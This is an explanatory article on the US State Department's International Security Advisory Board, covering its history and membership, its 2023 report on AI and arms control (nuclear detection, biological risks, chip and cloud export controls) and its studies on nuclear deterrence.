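# The US State Department's International Security Advisory Board on AI and arms control

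## What is the International Security Advisory Board, and who has sat on it?

The International Security Advisory Board (ISAB) is a panel of experts, most of them from outside government, that advises the US Secretary of State on arms control and international security. It is a federal advisory committee, which means that it operates under the Federal Advisory Committee Act and has no power to make decisions. It has studied subjects from space policy to terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and in October 2023 it approved a report on what artificial intelligence means for arms control (the AI report). Its last documented activity is a meeting that the State Department scheduled for October 2024, and it is uncertain whether the board still exists at the end of 2026.

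Arms control means agreements or restraints that limit weapons or how states use them. One example is New START, a treaty that capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia until it expired in February 2026. Nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from spreading to more states or groups. Verification means checking whether a state keeps to an arms control agreement, for instance by sending inspectors to count missiles. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons. It depends partly on verification, because a government that can count its rival's missiles has less reason to assume the worst and build more of its own.

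### Origins

The Kennedy administration set up an independent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, and the Clinton administration folded it into the State Department in 1999, as Kimball (2025) recounts in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*. A committee had advised the agency's director. In June 1999, the State Department notice *Secretary of State's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Advisory Board* (1999) announced that a board of that name would replace the committee and continue its work on landmines, space policy and verification. The department also gave the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security the power to appoint the board's members, evaluate their reports and pass them on.

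The new board's chair was Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised administrations of both parties and had consulted for the nuclear weapons laboratories for decades. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Richard Garwin, Eminent Physicist and Longtime Board Member, Passes Away at 97* puts his time as chair at seven years. That must include time chairing the older committee, since the renamed board was less than two years old when George W. Bush became president.

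The Bush administration dismissed the entire board, according to Garwin's account in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* (2001). John Bolton, the Under Secretary at the time, told Garwin that a new committee would follow, but for years none did. The case study's date, two days before Bush's inauguration, cannot be that of the dismissal; the group compiled the series between 2004 and 2010. In *Arms Control and Nonproliferation Advisory Board* (2006), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis welcomed the board's return "four years on", which would put the dismissal in 2001 or early 2002.

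Condoleezza Rice re-established the board as Secretary of State in late 2005. It first met on 30 January 2006, with 17 members and Fred Thompson, a former senator, in the chair. The department chose an entirely new membership instead of restoring Garwin's panel, and the new board leaned towards the defence establishment. It included the director of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, a Boeing missile defence executive, a former Lockheed Martin vice president, two former CIA officials, and James Schlesinger, who had been Secretary of Defense under Nixon and Ford. Another member, Kathleen Bailey, had written a paper calling the treaty to ban nuclear tests the worst arms control treaty ever. Members from other backgrounds included Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Amy Sands, a dean at the Monterey Institute of International Studies.

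The board's present name dates from the following winter. The State Department's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation Advisory Board (ACNAB) Meeting Notice* (2006), which it signed at the end of September and published in the Federal Register in October, still used the old name. By early January 2007, the department's *International Security Advisory Board (ISAB) Meeting Notice; Closed Meeting* (2007) called the board the ISAB, "formerly" the Arms Control and Nonproliferation Advisory Board. Neither notice gives a reason for the change. The remit stayed the same, since both notices describe the board's purpose in identical words. Perhaps "international security" suited a board whose agenda already included terrorism and space, but that is a guess.

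### Charter and working method

The fullest public account of the board's rules is its State Department charter, in an undated version that a web archive saved in October 2012. The Under Secretary appoints up to 30 members for two-year terms, can reappoint or remove them at will, and picks the chair. The State Department's *Amendment to Section IV, Part A of the International Security Advisory Board* (2007) had earlier raised the cap to 25, partly so that the board could run more studies at once. Every member must hold a Top Secret clearance. Members from outside government count as special government employees, and the department pays them for the time they serve at the top rate of the ordinary civil service scale, plus travel. The department put the board's annual cost at no more than $287,000 and two and a half staff-years.

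The board meets about once a quarter. Meetings are supposed to be open unless they deal with classified matters, but the board exists mainly to discuss such matters, and the notices from 2006, 2007 and 2024 are all for closed sessions.

The charter expires two years after filing unless the department renews it. The department has also used renewals to widen the board's remit. The State Department's *Renewal of International Security Advisory Board Charter* (2017) still listed arms control, disarmament, nonproliferation, international security and related public diplomacy. The Federal Register's *Renewal of International Security Advisory Board Charter* (2021) added outer space, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and "the national security aspects of emerging technologies", so the remit already covered AI when the board took up the subject.

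Probably no statute requires the State Department to have the board. The older charter rests on section 2581(f) of title 22 of the US Code, which covers advice to the Secretary on arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament. The 2021 renewal notice cites only the Federal Advisory Committee Act and its implementing rules. The State Department's *Renewal of International Security Advisory Board Charter* (2023) cites section 2651a of title 22, which covers the department's organisation in general. The department seems to have moved from a specific arms control provision to its general power over its own structure, though the comparison is rough because a renewal notice is not a charter.

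The board is optional even under the older charter, because the department's approval of that document also serves as a finding that the board is in the public interest. Agencies make that finding for committees they set up at their own discretion. The department also operated without any such board for roughly four years after Garwin's dismissal.

The Secretary or the Under Secretary requests a study, and written terms of reference set its question. These terms are sometimes public. In January 2008, for example, Lewis posted the terms for a study of China after the board had taken down its own link to them. The Under Secretary can authorise a subcommittee or an ad hoc group to do the work. That group reports to the full board and may not give its findings directly to the department, which prevents a few members from speaking for the whole board.

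Members discuss work in progress at the closed quarterly meetings. The State Department's *International Security Advisory Board (ISAB) Meeting Notice; Closed Meeting* (2024) lists three continuing studies on the June 2024 agenda: one on biotechnology and military-civil fusion (China's policy of pooling civilian and military technology), one on multilateral disarmament bodies, and one on security cooperation and arms transfers.

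Once the full board approves a report, it goes to the Secretary. The charter routes it through the Under Secretary, and the Belfer Center at Harvard described the same route when one of its directors joined the board, but the State Department (2009) web page about the board said recommendations went to the Secretary "directly". The report can then be published if it is unclassified. The board approved the AI report on 31 October 2023, and the public could read it on 16 November. The charter doesn't require the Secretary to reply to a report or act on it.

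The board depends heavily on the Under Secretary, who can request its studies, appoints and removes its members, and manages the policies they comment on. Members also report to the Secretary through the Under Secretary. The department calls the board's advice independent, and individual members may well be independent, but the board has no protection if an administration no longer wants its advice.

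### Chairs and members

Paul Wolfowitz, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense and a leading advocate of the Iraq war, succeeded Thompson as chair. Lewis confirmed the appointment in January 2008 in *It's Official, Wolfie Is Back*. He was less bothered by Wolfowitz than by the rest of the board. He thought the membership had become one-sided, especially because Sands had left after a report on space that he considered awful.

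The board changed character under the Obama administration. William Perry, Secretary of Defense under Clinton, became chair, and Ploughshares' *Joe Cirincione joins the Secretary of State's International Security Advisory Board* described the new members as coming from across the political spectrum. A group photograph from October 2011 on the State Department's *International Security Advisory Board (ISAB)* page supports that description. It includes both Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to two Republican presidents, and Cirincione, who ran a foundation that funds work against nuclear weapons.

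On 28 June 2013, Secretary of State John Kerry named former senator Gary Hart to succeed Perry as chairman. In the announcement, published in the Council for a Livable World's *Board Member, Sen. Gary Hart Named Chairman of the International Security Advisory Board* (2013), Kerry praised Perry's "two very productive years", so Perry's tenure probably began in 2011. Perry stayed on as an ordinary member. Charles Curtis served as Hart's vice-chair, and Sands returned for a two-year term, according to Middlebury, the college that had absorbed her institute.

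The first Trump administration renewed the board's charter in August 2017, but it is unclear who chaired the board after Hart, between 2017 and 2021, or whether it had any members in those years.

In October 2022 the Biden administration's Under Secretary, Bonnie Jenkins, announced 22 members. Their first subject was to be the threat that climate change and scarce resources pose to international security; AI came later. Cooper (2024), *Bonnie Jenkins Announces Members of International Security Advisory Board*, gives each member's job but does not identify a chair. It lists Edwin Dorn, an emeritus professor at the University of Texas at Austin, as an ordinary member.

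Nine of the 22 held university posts, including Lewis, by then a professor at Middlebury, and Shirley Ann Jackson, the president of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, who had also sat on Perry's board. Four worked for the government, counting a research fellow at the National Defense University. They included Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, and Heather Hurlburt, chief of staff to the US Trade Representative. The other nine came from think tanks, professional bodies, advocacy groups and non-profit organisations, including the Arms Control Association and Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons.

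Three members worked mainly on health and disease, which fits the board's role in advising on biological weapons. No listed member held a job at an AI company or in a computer science department, so any knowledge the board had of AI came from experience that the job titles don't show or from people it consulted.

Unlike the 2006 list, the 2022 list includes arms control organisations, and it no longer includes the weapons laboratory or the missile defence contractor. Lewis complained in 2008 that the board was one-sided, and a conservative could have complained that the 2022 board leaned too far the other way. An Under Secretary decides what counts as the balance of viewpoints that the charter calls for.

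### The board since January 2025

The charter renewed in June 2023 would have run out around June 2025. No notice of a further renewal or order dismissing the members has come to light. The last public record of the board's work is the State Department's *International Security Advisory Board (ISAB) Meeting Notice* (2024), which announced a closed meeting for 30 October 2024 with the same three studies on the agenda as in June.

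At least two members, Lewis and Hurlburt, left in 2025. Lewis's biography on Arms Control Wonk dates his service from 2022 to 2025, and *Caroline Zier*, a page of profiles from the Leadership Council for Women in National Security, gives the same years for Hurlburt. Two-year terms that began in October 2022 would have ended in October 2024, so both presumably were reappointed or had their terms extended. Their departure is equally consistent with a dismissal and with the expiry of the board's charter, which would need no announcement.

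Other advisers did lose their posts that spring. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) reported that in late April 2025 President Trump dismissed all nine members of the State Department's Historical Advisory Committee, which oversees the official record of US foreign policy. The Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025) ended the service of members across the Pentagon's advisory committees but allowed individual exceptions. These cases make it more likely that the ISAB's members were also removed, but they involve other committees, and the board's legal status remains unsettled.

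The Under Secretary's office, which sponsors the board, has gone from overseeing three bureaus to five since Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganised the department in July 2025. Thomas DiNanno, who became Under Secretary that October, described the changes to the Senate in DiNanno (2026), *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*. The arms control and nonproliferation bureaus have merged. The bureaus for counterterrorism and for narcotics and law enforcement have moved in from elsewhere in the department, and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats handles hostile uses of technology, including AI. DiNanno also listed three smaller offices under his control. He did not mention the board, but he had no particular reason to, since it is an advisory committee and not an office.

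Current and former officials cited by Kimball expected the merger to reduce the government's capacity for arms control. Two former deputy assistant secretaries disagreed in Schwartz and Wier (2025), *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans for Reorganizing the State Department*. They argued that the real obstacle to arms control was Russia and China's lack of interest, and that an Under Secretary with more money and more programmes would have more influence inside the department.

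They were less happy about staffing. In fiscal year 2024, the Under Secretary's office was the smallest of its kind in the department, and the next smallest had almost 50 percent more people. The charter requires that office to support the board, so any revived board would compete for its staff with arms control, counterterrorism and drug enforcement.

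## What did the board's 2023 report on AI find and recommend?

The board concluded that AI could help the United States spot secret nuclear weapons programmes earlier, but would probably make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop. It also pointed out that Chinese companies prevented by export controls from buying AI chips could still rent them through the cloud. The US government left that gap open for another three years, then dealt with it more strictly than the board had recommended.

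### How the board made the report

Under Secretary Bonnie Jenkins requested the study on 18 October 2022 and wanted it by April 2023. The Commerce Department had restricted sales of advanced chips to China eleven days earlier, and OpenAI released ChatGPT six weeks after the request. An eight-member group wrote the report under Shirley Ann Jackson, a physicist who had chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1990s. The full board approved it on 31 October 2023, half a year late. The delay may have helped, because by April the group would have had only a few months of experience with chatbots.

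Edwin Dorn, who was listed as an ordinary member in the 2022 announcement, signed the report's covering letter as chair. Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) quotes his warning that the department and its partners would need to make "fundamental changes" to handle AI.

The only AI companies the report names among those consulted are OpenAI and Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Both had something at stake, since OpenAI builds the kind of model that the board thought might need an export licence, and Palantir sells the kind of software that the board's nuclear proposal would need. These interests are no reason to dismiss the advice, but two companies are a small sample of the industry.

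Jenkins had set the board eight tasks. The board sorted its answers into seven areas, which according to ExecutiveGov include nuclear proliferation, biological and chemical threats, autonomous weapons, supply chains and exports, and human rights. The report covers the request unevenly, giving little space to crisis stability, the part of strategic stability that concerns striking first, and almost none to quantum technology. The gap on quantum technology is easy to excuse because quantum computers had no military use in 2023, but the thin coverage of crisis stability is a weakness in a study of arms control. AI could make nuclear war more likely without anyone building a new weapon if it helps one country find another's hidden missiles or cuts the time leaders have to judge a warning.

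### Spotting a nuclear programme early

The board wanted to detect secret nuclear weapons programmes before any weapons material exists, by looking for patterns in civilian and dual-use research (research with both peaceful and military applications). Governments usually find these programmes by their physical traces, such as an enrichment plant in a satellite photograph, uranium particles picked up by inspectors, or a shipment of centrifuge parts stopped at customs. By then the country may be well on its way to a bomb.

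A system of this kind might gather a country's scientific papers, patents, equipment purchases and research partnerships. Software would learn what an ordinary civilian programme looks like and flag programmes that differ for human analysts to review. In the passages that Nextgov quotes, the board expected AI to help judge how useful a particular scientific advance would be in a weapon and whether a country's intentions were shifting "from civilian to military use". It recommended that the State Department and the intelligence agencies use this approach to add "early detection and deterrence" to their existing work. Early detection can deter weapons programmes because a government that expects to be caught at the research stage has less reason to start one.

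There is a good precedent for searching scientific literature for signs of a weapons program. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Allies were probably working on a bomb. He was right, years before the first test. But Flyorov was an expert reading a small literature in his own field. Nobody can read everything now published in nuclear physics, materials science and engineering, which is the best argument for using software.

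Intent is harder to infer than capability. Much of the research behind a bomb also applies to power reactors, so the same data can fit both explanations. Machine learning also needs examples, and only about thirty countries have ever explored building nuclear weapons, most of them before research records were digital. A government that knows about the system can also try to fool it. For example, Allied physicists would have hidden the clue Flyorov noticed if they had kept publishing unimportant papers.

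The board gave no error rates for these methods, so it is hard to say how useful an alarm would be. As an invented example, suppose the world has 200 civilian nuclear programmes and governments have secretly diverted 2 of them to weapons. Suppose also that a detector catches 90 percent of diverted programmes and wrongly flags 5 percent of peaceful ones. On average, it would flag 1.8 of the 2 diverted programmes and 9.9 of the 198 peaceful ones, so only about 15 percent of its roughly 12 alarms would be real.

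The detector in this example is quite accurate, but most of its alarms are false because far more programmes are peaceful than diverted. For half the alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent. Adding a second test helps more. If analysts retested the 12 flagged programmes with the same error rates, about 77 percent of those flagged both times would be real cases. However, the two tests together would catch only 81 percent of diverted programmes. The calculation also assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which they would not be if both tests relied on the same published research. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as satellite images or an inspection.

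The proposal makes sense as a way to decide where to look, but an alarm from such a system would be a poor basis for an accusation, let alone for sanctions or a military strike. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that Iraq had already ended, and in that case the intelligence agencies had far more evidence than publication patterns. The board was right that earlier warning would be valuable, but it should have said how many false alarms it would accept. Any working system would probably be secret, so it is hard to tell in 2026 how much of the proposal the government has adopted.

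### Biological and chemical weapons

The board was less optimistic about biology and chemistry. It wrote in the report's summary that AI is "potentially likely" to lower the barriers to biological and chemical weapons, but in the body that AI is "likely" to do so. Anyone who reads only the summary gets a much weaker warning, or perhaps no warning at all, because "potentially likely" could describe almost anything. The phrase looks like a compromise between members who disagreed, though it may just be careless editing. Nextgov quoted the firmer version.

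The board thought AI could speed up research into toxic agents. Someone looking for a new agent would normally have to make and test many candidates in a laboratory. A model trained on chemical or biological data can rank candidates on a computer, so only the most promising need testing. An attacker would still have to produce the agent, keep it stable and spread it, and a list of candidate molecules does not help much with those steps.

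The board called both the risks and their timeline "uncertain" and found "no consensus" in the US government on how to approach them. AI companies have since become more worried. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. These safeguards are a precaution and don't prove that the board was right, but neither company had thought them necessary in 2023.

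Some of the board's advice here was vague, such as telling the State Department to work more closely with biotechnology companies and to develop with allies a shared understanding of the risks and "common levers" against misuse. Its advice on gene synthesis screening was more concrete. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening is attractive as a response to AI because it doesn't depend on controlling the software, since anyone who designs a pathogen still needs physical DNA to build it.

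President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the day before the board approved its report, had already called for a screening framework, and the White House science office published one in April 2024. Under the framework, researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025, President Trump told the office to revise or replace it. The board's advice agreed with the Biden administration's policy, but there is little reason to think it caused that policy.

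### Chips, cloud computing and models

The board's most specific advice concerned export controls. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The board found that the controls "have left gaps", particularly for computing power rented through the cloud. A Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in Singapore or Virginia, for example, and train a model there without importing them.

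This was legal because of an earlier ruling. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs most export controls, ruled in January 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud did not count as an export. It confirmed this in 2014. The ruling made sense when cloud customers mostly wanted storage and web hosting, but it meant that the 2022 controls covered the chips and not their use.

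The board proposed know-your-customer checks, which would require cloud companies to identify who rents their computing power. Every customer would go through a light check, and those who rented more than a set amount of computing power would go through a full one. The board also wanted allied countries to adopt the same system, since customers could otherwise avoid the checks by renting from a provider in a country without them.

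The report opposed a blanket ban. There is a good case for that position, because most companies that rent cloud computing use it for ordinary business, and a ban would cut them off because of the few that train powerful models. It would also send them to foreign competitors, where the US government would learn nothing about what they were doing. But identity checks are only as reliable as the documents behind them. A Chinese laboratory could rent through a shell company in a third country, or divide its work between several providers to stay under the threshold. Whether checks are enough depends on how hard customers try to evade them, and a company that needs thousands of chips has strong reasons to try.

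The board suggested export licences for the riskiest AI models. Such licences are meant to control the finished product as well as the chips used to make it. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training.

The Commerce Department proposed its own know-your-customer rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The proposal resembles the board's two levels of checking, but it did not cover domestic customers or bind foreign cloud companies that were not reselling American services.

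The resemblance is probably a coincidence. The proposal rested on executive orders from January 2021 and 30 October 2023, both issued before the board approved its report. Its main purpose was also different. When BIS announced it, the official in charge presented it as a warning to "foreign malicious cyber actors" who used American cloud services, and he did not focus on China's access to chips. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, drew on a copy in March 2025 in which the rule was still a proposal. It is unclear whether Commerce has acted on it since.

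The United States got further with the board's idea of licensing models, adopting it in regulations but dropping it before anyone could find out whether it worked. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that the rule also controlled the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally removed it in November 2026.

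Know-your-customer checks reappeared in January 2026, when the Commerce Department loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. The department had been rejecting nearly all requests to sell these chips, but it agreed to review sales of some, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, which include customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

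The government finally addressed the cloud gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to customers from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres that serve subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

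"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when the board was writing, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is plenty for a business running ordinary AI software, but far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time. An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because linked data centres count together. A customer might still split its work between unrelated operators, though training one large model that way would be slow and awkward.

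Like the board, the rule distinguishes between small and large users, but it requires a licence for large Chinese users, whereas the board proposed checking them thoroughly. The checks will probably happen anyway, because exporters must act on what they know about a data centre's customers. They will ask the operator, which will have to find out who its customers are and who owns them. Morrison Foerster advises companies to review their customer checks for this reason.

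The administration also pursued the board's goal of allied adoption differently. The rule applies to American chips wherever they are, including inside foreign-made equipment, so it can take effect without other governments' agreement. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers that meet its conditions. This approach is faster than persuading allies to pass their own laws, but it gives those countries less reason to help with enforcement and does not cover data centres that run on chips outside American jurisdiction.

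There is some dispute about the gap the board described. Morrison Foerster says the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* states more clearly that export controls did not bar remote access before November 2026. The second view fits better with the board's account and the bureau's opinions from 2009 and 2014.

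The State Department controlled none of these rules. Commerce runs the controls on chips and other goods with civilian uses, and BIS (2026) attributes the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Secretary of State could argue for the board's ideas inside the government but could not put them into effect. The State Department does run the US Munitions List, which covers exports of weapons and military technology, and the board asked what AI-related goods, software and technology should be on it. The department could have acted alone on that question, but the board did not work out an answer in as much detail as it gave to cloud computing.

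### Staffing

The board thought that the State Department had too few people who understood AI. Its most distinctive suggestion was a "diplomatic reserve" of technologists whom the department could call on when needed. This would suit people who would never give up a job at an AI company for a civil service career but might spend a few months on a negotiation. It would also create conflicts of interest, because they might be advising on rules for their own employers.

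The department already had an office working on AI. *Testimony of U.S. Department of State Chief Data & AI Officer* (Graviss, 2023), given the day before the board's report came out, described a Center for Analytics that was spreading the use of AI across the department. But that office dealt with AI as a tool for diplomats' own work, and the board wanted expertise on AI as a subject of diplomacy, which calls for different people.

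There is no sign that the department set up the reserve. It laid off more than 1,300 employees in July 2025, which seems to conflict with the board's advice. The reorganisation that month also created the Bureau of Emerging Threats, which gives AI a clearer place in the department than it had in 2023. It is unclear whether the bureau has the technical staff the board wanted, and nothing links its creation to the report.

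### Reactions, and a report with a similar origin

The report attracted little public comment. Nextgov and ExecutiveGov summarised it without criticising it when the department released it on 16 November 2023. It probably received less attention because Biden had signed his executive order on AI on 30 October and Britain had held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

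In March 2024, four months after the board's report, the company Gladstone AI published *Defense in Depth*, an action plan on advanced AI that the State Department had commissioned. It got far more attention than the board's report. Gladstone warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity with extinction, and it called for a new federal agency and legal limits on the computing power that companies use to train models. The board had no part in the plan. The board's report focused on weapons and arms control agreements, and its proposals for industry were much milder. Neither document was government policy, and Gladstone's carried a disclaimer that it did not reflect the department's views.

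## What have its other studies said about new technologies and strategic stability?

The board's nuclear studies became less ambitious in the decade before the AI report. In 2012 the board described how the United States and Russia might stop needing nuclear weapons to feel safe from each other. By 2023 it was looking for ways to keep a competition among three nuclear powers from getting out of control. In both studies it stressed the importance of governments being able to see what their rivals were doing.

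### Mutual assured stability

Mutual assured destruction means the United States and Russia can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither gains by attacking. It has probably helped prevent a nuclear war, but it leaves both countries exposed to a false alarm. Ellen Tauscher, then the Under Secretary, asked the board how the United States could move to "mutual assured stability", and what would have to happen before it could safely give up most or all of its nuclear weapons.

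The International Security Advisory Board's *Report on Mutual Assured Stability* (2012) defines mutual assured stability as a relationship in which nuclear weapons are no longer central to security. The countries would have no major disputes over ideology, territory or resources, and they would gain enough from peaceful ties to offset whatever they might hope to win in a nuclear conflict. This is harder to check than deterrence because, while satellites and inspectors can count a rival's missiles, a government would also need to know what its rival wants, even after a change of leader.

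The board said it was setting aside the goal of a world without adversaries, which it thought might be unrealistic. But a relationship free of disputes over ideology, territory and resources is almost as ambitious a goal. Three members objected in a footnote that these conditions would probably never arise and that substantial cuts in nuclear weapons didn't depend on them. History supports their objection, since Washington and Moscow agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, during the Cold War.

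The practical proposals were better than the definition, and the most useful of the 18 recommendations dealt with warning and surprise. The board wanted the two countries to share early-warning data and jointly monitor missile launches by satellite. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin before they realised the rocket was harmless. Shared data might have helped them realise this sooner. The board also suggested that each side give five years' notice before deploying a new nuclear system, declare its stocks of bomb material, and explain how it would react if someone else used a nuclear weapon.

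Other recommendations, such as joint work on tuberculosis, drug trafficking and oil exploration, had little to do with weapons. The board reasoned that countries which benefit from each other have more to lose from a war.

In *International Security Advisory Board's Misplaced Focus a Cause for Concern*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Spring and Dodge (2012) objected that the board had looked almost entirely at Russia and passed over North Korea, which already had nuclear weapons, and Iran, which had a nuclear programme. They thought the board undervalued missile defence and pointed out that it had answered only one of Tauscher's six questions. They also asked why it had dropped its 2007 advice, which called for modernising the deterrent and dismissed a world without nuclear weapons as utopian. The most likely explanation is that a different administration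 had appointed different members.

The board reasonably started with Russia, because American and Russian stockpiles were far larger than any other country's. It named China as the most important next step and referred readers to its separate study of stability with China, so it is wrong to say that it left China out. It also wanted the government to check how each step with Russia affected other countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative highlighted this point in its summary, though it was hardly neutral, since its president emeritus was the board's vice-chair. But the report never names North Korea or Iran. That is a flaw in a report on very low numbers of nuclear weapons, because Japan and South Korea would be among the first to ask what such cuts meant for their protection.

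Later events undercut the board's report more than Heritage's criticism did. Two of the board's economic proposals were soon fulfilled, as Russia joined the World Trade Organization eight days after the report's date and Congress lifted the Cold War trade restrictions known as Jackson-Vanik that December. But Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The board had warned that failure to build its "essential components" could call the whole goal into question.

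### Deterring two rivals at once

The International Security Advisory Board published a framework for international stability in cyberspace in 2014. Its next big study of deterrence, the *Report on Deterrence in a World of Nuclear Multipolarity* (2023), came nine years later. Bonnie Jenkins requested it on the same day as the AI report, and the board approved both on 31 October 2023. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House arms control official, chaired the group that wrote the deterrence report.

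The Pentagon projected that China could have 1,500 warheads by 2035, so it no longer looked safe to assume, as American planners had for decades, that forces able to deter Moscow could also deter Beijing. Deterrence also requires knowing what you want to prevent and what the other side values, and the board thought Russian and Chinese aims were both unclear. If the United States were fighting one of them, the other might take the chance to attack an American ally. Allies in Europe and Asia also compete for American attention, so reassuring one region can worry the other. Washington would find it hard to accept a long-term limit with Russia while China kept building without one.

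The board still concluded that the United States did not need more warheads than Russia and China combined, only the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on both at once. Trying to match their total could lead to an arms race, because the board thought that Russia might match any significant American increase. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Russia deploys 1,550 warheads, the New START limit, and China deploys 1,500. The United States would need 3,050 to equal them. If Russia then built up to 3,050 as well, the United States would need 4,550. Each round would add another 1,500 for as long as Russia insisted on equality with the United States and the United States insisted on equality with both.

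This argument is weaker if the United States plans to destroy an enemy's missiles before they can be launched. Every new Chinese silo is then another target, so a larger Chinese arsenal does call for more American warheads. The board did not analyze that case or say how many warheads its standard required.

The Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan congressional panel, reported the same autumn and was more alarmed than the board. *A New Nuclear Age?* (Younis 2024) notes that both panels rejected the goal of outnumbering Russia and China combined. But the commission warned of opportunistic or coordinated aggression between 2027 and 2035, and it wanted more nuclear weapons suited to regional wars. Its vice-chair, Jon Kyl, told the Senate that this amounted to endorsing a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, which the Biden administration had tried to cancel. The board thought Russia and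 China might never trust each other enough to plan a joint attack. It would consider new weapons only if they met a military need and there were reliable signs that existing ones were failing to deter.

The two panels were closer than this suggests, because the board also worried about opportunism. If China attacked Taiwan while American forces were busy in Europe, it would matter little whether Moscow had agreed beforehand. The main disagreement was that the commission wanted more weapons as a precaution, while the board wanted evidence first. The Pentagon moved towards the commission's position, and by August 2024 it was going ahead with the cruise missile and a new version of the B61 bomb. Younis thought these choices reflected military need rather than what the board called a "match mindset", in which a country builds a weapon to show resolve because its rival has one.

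Sam Stanton of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies was much harsher in Global Security Review's *The State Department Assessment of American Nuclear Deterrence*. He complained that the board had neglected deterrence by denial, which means convincing an attacker that an attack will fail. He also thought the board was wrong to call Russian and Chinese aims unclear, given how much researchers have published on both countries' nuclear doctrine.

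Stanton is right about denial. The board included it in its definition of deterrence but said little about how the State Department could help allies achieve it. His second complaint is less convincing, since no one can learn from a published doctrine what a leader would do when losing a war. He also faulted the board for not calling for better analysis of foreign governments, but it did call for this, and it described the shortage of Mandarin speakers who understand nuclear strategy as an urgent problem.

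### Satellites, warning systems and AI

The board was interested in new technologies mainly for how they might affect a crisis. Satellites detect missile launches and carry orders to nuclear forces, so a government that suddenly loses them may think a nuclear attack is coming. The board therefore listed Russian and Chinese anti-satellite weapons among the risks of escalation. It suggested agreements not to conduct destructive tests of these weapons and not to harm satellites used for surveillance or communications.

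It also proposed a multilateral ban on testing fractional orbital bombardment systems, which place a nuclear weapon in partial orbit before bringing it down on its target. Such a weapon can approach from an unexpected direction, such as over the South Pole, and avoid radars that face north. A ban on tests would be fairly easy to monitor because other countries can track objects in orbit, though they might argue about whether a flight was a weapons test or a space launch.

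These proposals are examples of what the board called behavioural arms control, which sets rules for what nuclear forces do instead of limiting how many weapons they have. Such rules can be informal, which suits governments that would never agree on a treaty. But they are also easy to abandon, and they don't stop an arsenal from growing.

The board mentioned AI only in passing. It counted an American AI initiative as behavioural arms control, and it suggested that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty might promise to keep a "human in the loop", an idea the United States and China later discussed. It did not give cyberattacks their own section, but its proposed "rules of the road" for protecting nuclear command systems could cover them.

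This is a serious gap, because the AI report also contained little on nuclear crises. When Jenkins requested the nuclear study, she had referred to competition "involving advanced technologies". Perhaps each group left the subject to the other.

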